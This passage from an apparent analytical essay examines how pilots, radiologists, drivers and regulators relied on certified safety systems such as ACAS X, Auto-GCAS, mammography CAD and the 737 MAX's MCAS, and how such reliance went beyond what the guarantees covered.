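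The effect of not meeting these conditions is easy to calculate. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before it would meet another aircraft at the same height. The other aircraft stays level, and the system issues no further advisory.

| Pilot's response | Starts after | Climbs at | Height gained when the aircraft meet |
|---|---|---|---|
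| As the proof assumes | 5 seconds | 1,500 feet per minute | 460 feet |
| Late | 12 seconds | 1,500 feet per minute | 290 feet |
| Late and weak | 14 seconds | 400 feet per minute | 70 feet |

The aircraft are 70 feet apart, less than the 100 feet that the theorem is supposed to guarantee. Yet Londner and Moss would have counted the last pilot as complying, because she reached 400 feet per minute within 15 seconds.

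The safety guarantee therefore depends on the reliance that it is meant to justify. This is logically sound, because a pilot who obeys makes the condition true, and she then has good reason to have obeyed. But checking works differently here than in the worked example from the theory section, where a check carried a fixed penalty and caught the failure. A pilot who spends eight seconds looking for the other aircraft before she responds has already broken an assumption of the proof. A pilot who has heard that ACAS X is "proved safe" and concludes that it will protect her whatever she does is also less likely to be protected.

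If crews responded to ACAS X as European crews responded to TCAS, just over half of their responses would meet the proof's assumption about the pilot. Crews may respond better if ACAS X gives them fewer needless advisories.

The later proof allows the other aircraft to manoeuvre, but its guarantee depends more on the pilot. It shows that she always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, as long as the other aircraft's vertical acceleration stays within a limit that hers can overcome. However, a surprised pilot may not choose that manoeuvre.

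Manufacturers can avoid having to assume how pilots will react by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents such a function, along with another that prevents some advisories, as an answer to poor compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator study, an automatic response increased full compliance in general, but it greatly reduced the share of time that pilots complied with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may be less willing to leave the automation in charge when its instruction looks dangerous.

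Training is the other remedy. Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report that traced many operational problems with TCAS to misunderstandings of its capabilities and limitations. Airlines that train crews on ACAS X could explain the proof's five-second condition to a randomly chosen half of the crews and compare the two groups' responses in later flight data. This would show whether crews rely on a guarantee more appropriately when they know its terms. It would not isolate the effect of certification, because both groups would fly the same approved system.

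### Ground warnings and nuisance alerts

Unneeded alerts have also been a problem in systems meant to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into terrain because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. Ground proximity warnings tell the pilot to pull up but don't control the aircraft. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why these warnings proved insufficient in military aircraft: false alarms can reduce trust, an incapacitated pilot can't respond, and a pilot who does respond may misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

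A certificate does little to keep pilots trusting a system after many false alarms, because they have seen for themselves that its warnings can be wrong. But Lyons and colleagues don't measure how much each of the three problems contributed to the crashes, so it is unclear how many happened because pilots had stopped believing the warnings.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it can save them only if they accept it. Its designers therefore made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and avoiding collisions their third.

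Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort, so that the designers could learn when an automatic recovery would get in the way. The pilots also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The designers used these flights to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the earliest moment an automatic recovery would not annoy the pilot and the last moment it would still clear the ground.

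An automatic system can avoid interrupting normal flying more easily than a warning can, because a warning must also leave the pilot time to react. Suppose a pilot normally pulls out of a dive two seconds before the last possible moment. A system that acts one second before that moment never interrupts her. A warning that leaves the same margin and gives her two seconds to react must sound three seconds before that moment, so she would hear it on every ordinary dive.

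### What changed F-16 pilots' trust

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who knew Auto-GCAS well. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms, and they became much more accepting once they no longer feared it would interfere. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its recovery manoeuvre resembled the one in their own training. Two arrows on the display, which move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, helped them anticipate when the system would act.

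During testing, these pilots watched the system perform its rarest and most important function, an experience that a certificate alone could not give them. An airline pilot may go ten years without a resolution advisory. But test pilots choose to work with unproven aircraft, and these pilots had helped develop the system, so their trust may not reflect what an ordinary squadron would think.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) followed Auto-GCAS into service and interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots' trust developed alongside a healthy scepticism and evidence that the system worked reliably, including lives saved. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first F-16 the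 system was credited with saving from hitting the ground was in Syria.

A report that a system prevented an accident is stronger evidence that the system works than an hour of uneventful flight, because the system acted when it was needed. But pilots can infer little from it about how often the system would fail, and those who hear only about successes could overestimate the system's reliability.

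Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which helped preserve their trust in the system. They may have been right about the cause, but a sensor failure is just as dangerous when the software is sound.

Both teams worried that the arrows could change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see how close she is to an automatic recovery might fly lower or more aggressively. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who expects the system always to save her could misuse it as a combat tool. The designers intended the recovery system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened when pilots flew without it.

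If a safety system prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into fatal danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. If riskier flying takes them into situations where the system prevents only 80% of crashes, five times as often would be enough. Interviews can reveal that pilots are tempted to take more risks, but only flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction could show how much more risk they take.

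### Trust from take-off to landing

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines reliance on a system still under development. The study used about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat aircraft that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, carried out between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed videos and flight data, and estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in charge.

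Pilots needed the least trust in the automation on the ground and the most during landing. Their trust grew during level flight, where the automation held its course more precisely than the test pilot did. They still preferred to fly some violent test manoeuvres themselves, although they knew the automation had finer control.

These estimates are weak evidence because the participants made them afterwards, and five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The participants also inferred their trust partly from when they had disconnected the autopilot, so low trust can't independently explain why they disconnected it. Low trust also wasn't always the reason for taking over. A test pilot occasionally did so during taxiing because the automation, though working as designed, was too slow for him.

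In the cockpit video, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disconnects the automation during take-off and the first part of the climb, then moved away once the aircraft was safely established in flight. He left the system in control but stayed ready to override it, which neither a trust score nor a count of disconnections would show.

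## Studies of approved tools in clinics and cars

Mammography has one of the longest records of what happens after a regulator approves a decision aid. In breast screening, radiologists check X-ray images of women without symptoms for signs of cancer. About five in a thousand of these women are diagnosed with cancer within a year. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on the images. US radiologists used it for most screening mammograms within about ten years of its approval. Cancer registries recorded which women developed cancer, so researchers could check whether radiologists had become more accurate.

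### What the approval covered

In June 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 through premarket approval, its most demanding route. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the system draws radiologists' attention to marked areas after their initial reading, so that they overlook less. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) note in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that the label also stated that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" if radiologists used the device as labelled.

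One of the assumptions (A) behind the guarantee is therefore that the radiologist reads the image before looking at the software's marks. The guarantee does not cover a radiologist who looks at the marks first. It also does not cover one who finds something suspicious and then dismisses it because the software left it unmarked, since the software was approved to prompt a second look, not to clear the rest of the image.

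The manufacturer also claimed a benefit, and that claim later became narrower. According to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a copy of an FDA record, the earlier claim was that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the device could lead to early detection of another 30,500. In February 2002, the FDA approved a replacement claim that the device could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found by screening in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

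Both versions describe what "could" happen. Such a potential benefit can be estimated by counting the cancers that the software marks and checking how many radiologists had acted on them without it, a method Povyakalo and colleagues describe. The estimate matches the real benefit only if radiologists act on every correct mark. In a University of Chicago study, they dismissed 70% of the correct marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. If radiologists did the same with the marks behind the 23.4% figure, the benefit would fall to about 7%.

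In the trade press, *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* (Oncology NEWS International) left out the "could" and reported that studies showed the device had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. A hospital manager who read this might well have expected the same improvement at her own hospital.

### Approval came first, but payment came before the boom

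Approval alone did not make CAD popular. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, three years after the FDA approved it. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

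This timing suggests that payment mattered more than approval, though insurers might not have paid for an unapproved device. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which made CAD easier to use. The rise in use therefore can't show how much confidence the approval gave anyone. A clinic may buy software because insurers pay for it, and its radiologists may then ignore the marks it makes.

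*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses, describes a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone outside the company that sells it had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw one alert at a time and could not judge how well the program worked across all patients.

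### Large comparisons of accuracy

The first large comparison covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that period, and all seven used the ImageChecker. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist called back for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist did not call back.

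| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

After the seven facilities started using CAD, radiologists called back more healthy women, and the number of biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but this could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. Even if the rise was real, radiologists called back about 157 more women for each extra cancer they found.

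Lehman and colleagues analyzed 3,159 cancers. After adjustment for differences between the women, their results are hard to reconcile with a gain in sensitivity of more than about one percentage point, far less than the eight points in the 1998 news report. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Radiologists with CAD did find slightly more cancers still confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 women compared with 0.9), but such cancers often grow slowly, so it is unclear how much these women benefited.

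Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution in attributing the lower sensitivity to CAD. These radiologists read only about one mammogram in eight without CAD, and they may have used it more on difficult images.

A team led by Gromet reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity while slightly increasing the number of women called back, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But the team compared CAD readings with earlier ones, so other changes over time could have contributed. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. That comparison is useful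 for a clinic that wants to save staff, but it doesn't show whether CAD makes a given reader better.

The number of false marks helps explain why CAD could mark nearly every cancer, as its developers had shown, without helping radiologists find many more. Lehman and colleagues calculate that CAD would, at best, reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, a radiologist would have to pick out the one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

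The approval covered a device that marks areas for a second look, so buyers who took it to mean that their own radiologists would find more cancers read it too broadly. Nobody seems to have asked buyers what they believed, though, and those who bought CAD because insurers paid for it could have understood the approval correctly. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year. In a commentary on their results, reported by MDedge, the family doctor Joshua Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD and argued that new medical technologies should be shown to be worthwhile in large studies of real use before society invests in them.

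### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when the software is wrong, which averages across thousands of mammograms can't show. They used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers on which the ImageChecker had failed. It had marked the wrong area in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty British readers judged the cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged them without it.

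| Type of case | Right decisions with CAD | Right decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD called back less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the images, but after Alberdi and colleagues removed six doubtful cases, readers with CAD still called back 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

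The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Readers with CAD also did nine points worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, where a missing mark can't be to blame. This difference was not statistically significant, but the group with CAD may have been generally more reluctant to call women back. Subtracting nine points from the gap for unmarked cancers leaves 16, a rough guide to how much the missing marks mattered.

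Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or noticed something suspicious and then decided it was harmless. In the second case, they would have been using the software for diagnosis, although it was meant only for detection.

Readers had some reason to be reassured by an image with no marks, because the software marked so many harmless areas that the absence of marks was informative. All 20 readers who used CAD had also taken part in an earlier trial with the same software, where between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in each set were cancers, compared with a third in the new set. The readers were not warned of this change, and several didn't notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found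 its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

In that earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without CAD, and the software made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that the average may have hidden two opposite effects. On 45 easier cancers, the 44 less skilled readers did 1.6 percentage points better with CAD. On the 15 harder cancers, the six most skilled readers did 14.5 points worse with it. That amounts to about 32 more correct decisions by the less skilled readers and 13 fewer by the most skilled.

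These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also identified the best readers by their results without CAD. Some of those readers had probably been lucky, and would have done worse the second time even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to matter much. If they are right, the label's promise about missed lesions did not hold for the readers who least needed the device.

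Wrong marks can also do harm, even when the final decision looks right. In a later analysis by Alberdi, reported in AuntMinnie's *CARS report*, marks made readers more likely both to notice an area and to consider it suspicious. In 13.5% of the recalls, the reader recalled the woman for something other than her cancer. These cases would count as successes in a study that measured only recalls.

Telling radiologists how often the software is wrong may not correct how they interpret the absence of an alarm. In the first experiment of *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the stated false alarm rate into account when the software found cancer, but not when it found none. In ordinary screening, this mistake makes little difference, because the chance that a woman without an alarm has cancer depends more on how many cancers the software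 misses. Suppose that five women in 1,000 have cancer and the software catches 90% of cancers. If it gives false alarms for 10% of healthy women, about one in 1,800 women without an alarm has cancer. If it gives them for 50%, the figure is about one in 1,000.

Warnings can reduce overreliance if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told participants about the benefits or costs of CAD before they searched mammograms. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced it, including when cancers were rarer. The label on an approved device is probably closer to the mild warning.

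### Newer AI and a trial of the whole system

Deep-learning software has largely replaced older software in research, and its trial results are much better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or medium scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

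According to Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had 44% less to read. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

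The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after radiologists saw nothing wrong. This rate should have risen if radiologists had relied on the AI so much that the dangerous cancers they overlooked outnumbered those it helped them find. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening with AI therefore found more cancers without causing radiologists to miss many more, though some radiologists may still have been misled.

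Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded. They estimated a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly lie between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The trial had established only that AI was not much worse on this measure.

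Results from everyday screening agree with the trial's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while calling back about the same number of women. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than MASAI that AI caused the differences.

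A hospital that buys the software from the Swedish trial may not get the same version. The trial used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% compared with 45.0%). This update seems to have been an improvement, but the trial results apply only to the older version, and an update that changes how many women receive the highest score would also change how many mammograms two radiologists read.

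Specialists also describe the software's official status differently. The comparison of versions calls it "FDA-cleared", while *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* calls it "FDA-approved". Clearance is the weaker status. The old ImageChecker had premarket approval, which is the stronger guarantee, but the newer software has better evidence, so a clinician who ranked the two by official status would put the worse-supported one first.

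Newer software can still mislead people when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British readers judged 60 mammograms with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This resembles Alberdi and colleagues' finding. The same people read in both conditions, so a difference between groups can't explain the drop. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had included unusually many AI errors.

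In another experiment in the review, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions may have served the same purpose as a certificate, but every participant saw them, so the experiment can't show how much trust they added.

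Clinics can also arrange the work so that such mistakes are harder to make. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. Under the old label, radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading first. Hiding the AI's result ensures that they do, and it prevents them from being reassured when the AI raises no alarm.

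### Working without the tool afterwards

A tool may help clinicians while they use it but make them worse at working without it. Sánchez reviews the evidence on colonoscopy software that finds adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In one randomised trial, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not.

Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to depend on the software's prompts. But the centres did not randomly assign patients to AI, and if doctors used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed.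 Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that more research needs to confirm.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that evidence on lost skill is still scarce, and that recent studies of everyday use have cast doubt on whether the software helps as much as the first trials suggested. Even if it does help, a guarantee about how well doctors perform with the software doesn't cover how well they perform when it is unavailable.

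### What cameras record in partly automated cars

Partial automation works as intended only if the driver keeps watching the road. Cameras inside the car can show how drivers' attention changes as they get used to the automation.

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology filmed 20 volunteers for a month, half of them in a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane. At first, drivers were about as attentive with the system on as when they drove manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to something like a phone while using it. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off as when they drove manually. The car and its instructions had not changed, so this shift probably came from experience. But with only ten drivers in each type of car, one or two careless people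 could have a large effect on the results.

Drivers can take a hand off the wheel and still watch the road. Morando, Gershon and colleagues examined drivers' glances in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021). Drivers looked at the road less just before they switched Autopilot off than just after. Both periods come from the same stretch of road, so the difference can't arise only because drivers use Autopilot on easier roads. However, drivers often take over because something needs their attention, which would make them look ahead more after the switch.

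Reminders change what drivers do, but not always as designers intended. IIHS recorded 14 people who were new to Autopilot driving about 12,000 miles with it over a month. The system reminded them to pay attention more than 3,800 times. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and many kept doing other things between reminders. A driver can pass the car's test for attention by nudging the wheel after each reminder, without actually paying attention.

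These recordings show more about drivers' hands and eyes than about whether drivers use the systems only on suitable roads. Some manufacturers leave little of that decision to the driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise works only on roads that the company has mapped. Tesla designed Autopilot's steering for motorways and similar roads but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, so drivers had to know where not to use it.

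### Approvals and audits of driving systems

None of these studies shows how official approval affects drivers. The American drivers in them had cars that the manufacturers had certified themselves, so they were not relying on a regulator's finding about the automation.

In October 2026, Tesla was still seeking the approval Europe requires for its supervised driving system. Like the proof of ACAS X, approval of a supervised system depends on an assumption about the user, in this case that the driver is watching. A buyer who hears only that regulators have approved the car's self-driving system could conclude that she needs to watch less, and by watching less she would violate that assumption.

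Audits of driverless cars can be even easier to misread. In November 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced that the certifier TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in unclear situations, and its programme for working with police and fire services. Both programmes matter for safety, but neither covers how well the car drives. A passenger who hears that Waymo has passed an independent safety audit may assume that the auditor tested the driving. Because she doesn't supervise the car, this mistake could affect her reliance on it only by changing whether she decides to ride.

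No study appears to have measured whether an approval or audit of this kind changed what drivers or passengers did. Simply comparing behavior before and after approval would not isolate its effect. Where a feature is illegal without approval, drivers can't use it beforehand. Once it is approved, the company advertises it, and owners start paying for it and gaining experience with it, all at about the same time. Comparing European with American drivers would not isolate the effect either, because their roads, rules and software versions differ.

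A car manufacturer could explain the terms of the approval to only a randomly chosen half of new owners, as airlines could with ACAS X crews. The cameras that already monitor drivers' attention could then record whether those owners spent more time watching the road than the other half.

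## Accident investigations in which a safeguard was trusted beyond its limits

Accident investigators can reconstruct a single case of misplaced reliance in more detail than any survey or camera study, because they have recordings, the manufacturer's documents and sometimes survivors' accounts. They can usually establish what the safeguard was supposed to do and which of its assumptions failed, but what the people involved believed is much harder to establish. In each case below, people were harmed in conditions beyond a safeguard's limits.

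### Air France 447 and the aircraft that could not stall

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The A330's computers normally prevent this. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, explains that the aircraft cannot stall, even with the stick held fully back, in "normal law", the usual rules by which the computers interpret the pilot's commands.

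Normal law depends on valid airspeed measurements, and ice crystals probably blocked the probes that supply them. The readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to "alternate law", which in this form has a stall warning but no stall protection. The icing gave the pilots wrong speeds for about a minute at most, but stall protection did not return for the rest of the flight.

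The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it was too slow to stay in the air. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilot's colleague had read out the change to alternate law, but BEA suggests that the pilot may not have understood what this meant and may have thought the aircraft was still protected, sharing "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". Nobody in the cockpit expressed this belief, and none of the crew survived to be asked about it. The investigators also consider that he may have feared he was flying too fast, followed an instrument that at times indicated he should raise the nose, and not taken in the stall warning because another alert had been sounding almost constantly. Any of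 these could have led to the same stick movements.

The evidence about other crews is better. BEA collected accounts of 17 similar events and found that crews had noticed the stall warning, but many thought it inconsistent with their situation. Pilots had little chance to learn otherwise. The two co-pilots on the accident flight had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises that concentrated on how the protections work in normal law. The message that announces alternate law reads "PROT LOST", although some protections can remain, so a pilot who read it could not tell exactly which protections had been lost.

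The warning then became misleading. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the right response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

Regulators and companies had also relied on safeguards beyond their limits, and this reliance is documented. In most aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall has to pull back on the controls to hold altitude, which is a physical clue that a stall is approaching. The A330 lacks this clue. Certification authorities had accepted its absence because the computers protect the aircraft, but in the form of alternate law that the crew faced, the aircraft had neither the clue nor the protection.

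Air France, Airbus and the authorities also knew that ice could block the probes. They considered the risk under control partly because pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. Yet the BEA examined 13 earlier incidents and found no sign that any of the crews had followed that procedure. Air France had begun fitting a newer model of probe only two days before the accident, starting with one aircraft.

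### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died. The safeguard was the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed and can switch itself on if the aircraft becomes too slow. Nobody had certified that it would do this in every mode, so this case involves only a description of the system's behavior, which is weaker than a guarantee.

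The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes an approach in which the aircraft was too high and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude selected earlier was above its current one. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

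The autothrottle's behavior also depended on the switches for the two pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have left HOLD mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. The crew roughly followed an informal practice at the airline of turning both off and then one back on, but the two were never off together. To know whether the autothrottle was controlling the aircraft's speed, the pilot would have needed to know how these switches affected it and what position they were in.

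The evidence of what the pilots believed is far stronger here than for Air France 447, because these pilots survived. Roger Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, writes that all three told investigators soon afterwards that they believed the autothrottle should have engaged and held the speed. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot flying said he was "astonished" that it had not.

The pilots who crashed had a reason to blame the aircraft, but other people had misunderstood the system too. In AIN's *Asiana 214*, the board member Robert Sumwalt recalls that a ground instructor at the airline had described the switch to HOLD as an anomaly. The head of 777 training at a large US airline told a contributor to Informa Markets that pilots had not understood it well at all before the accident. Four years after the accident, the contributor asked a United Airlines captain about it in the cockpit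 of a 777, and the captain got it wrong. AOPA quotes Sumwalt as saying of the manuals that "if you piece it all together, you could understand this". KQED adds that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

A false belief about the autothrottle explains why nobody expected to have to add power, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody watched the airspeed, which pilots should do whatever they believe about the autothrottle. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, without saying how much each contributed. The airline encouraged its pilots to use automation fully and gave them little practice at flying by hand. If many 777 pilots misunderstood HOLD, most did so without harm. The 777 had been in service for 18 years before this accident, its first crash in which passengers died.

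### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air too steeply. In both accidents, the sensor's reading was wrong.

To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer rates how dangerous each failure would be, and a worse rating requires stronger defences. According to the NTSB's recommendations, Boeing assumed in its assessments for the 737 MAX that pilots would respond immediately and appropriately if MCAS, an automated system, moved the controls by mistake. Flying magazine reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the tailplane keeps moving by itself, and so left MCAS out of their training.

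The 737 MAX's certification, like the proof of ACAS X, depended on how pilots would behave. Airlines can teach ACAS X crews the response that the proof assumes, but 737 MAX pilots generally did not know before the first accident that MCAS existed. They could not have read too much into a guarantee about it, and the people who assessed the aircraft made that mistake.

Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator. According to Aerospace America, the tests left out the vibrating control column and other alerts because the tests concerned MCAS moving the controls "regardless of underlying cause". But the cause mattered in the accidents, because the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the alerts. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) recommended that the FAA have such safety assessments redone. It noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make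 assumptions like Boeing's without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

Boeing's assessment is unusually good evidence because engineers wrote it before anyone knew there would be an accident. But engineers don't always believe the assumptions they write down, and may use a figure because the rules permit it. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, years before certification, and had judged the result catastrophic. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. Some of what looks like an over-broad reading by the regulator therefore happened because it was misled about what it was approving.

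Slow reactions by the pilots do not fully explain the accidents either. In the first accident, the Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but the crew never cut power to the tailplane's motor. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the Ethiopian crew did cut the power, then restored it because they were flying too fast to move the tailplane by hand. It also reports that another crew had used the right procedure in similar circumstances on an earlier flight of the same Lion Air aircraft.

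So some crews could meet the assumption, but the assessment depended on how many could. Regulators generally require that a failure that would destroy an aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a faulty sensor triggered such software once in ten million flight hours, crews would have to cope with it 99 times out of 100 to meet that standard. Crews coped on one of the three flights known to have had the fault.

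### The Therac-25 and the impossible overdose

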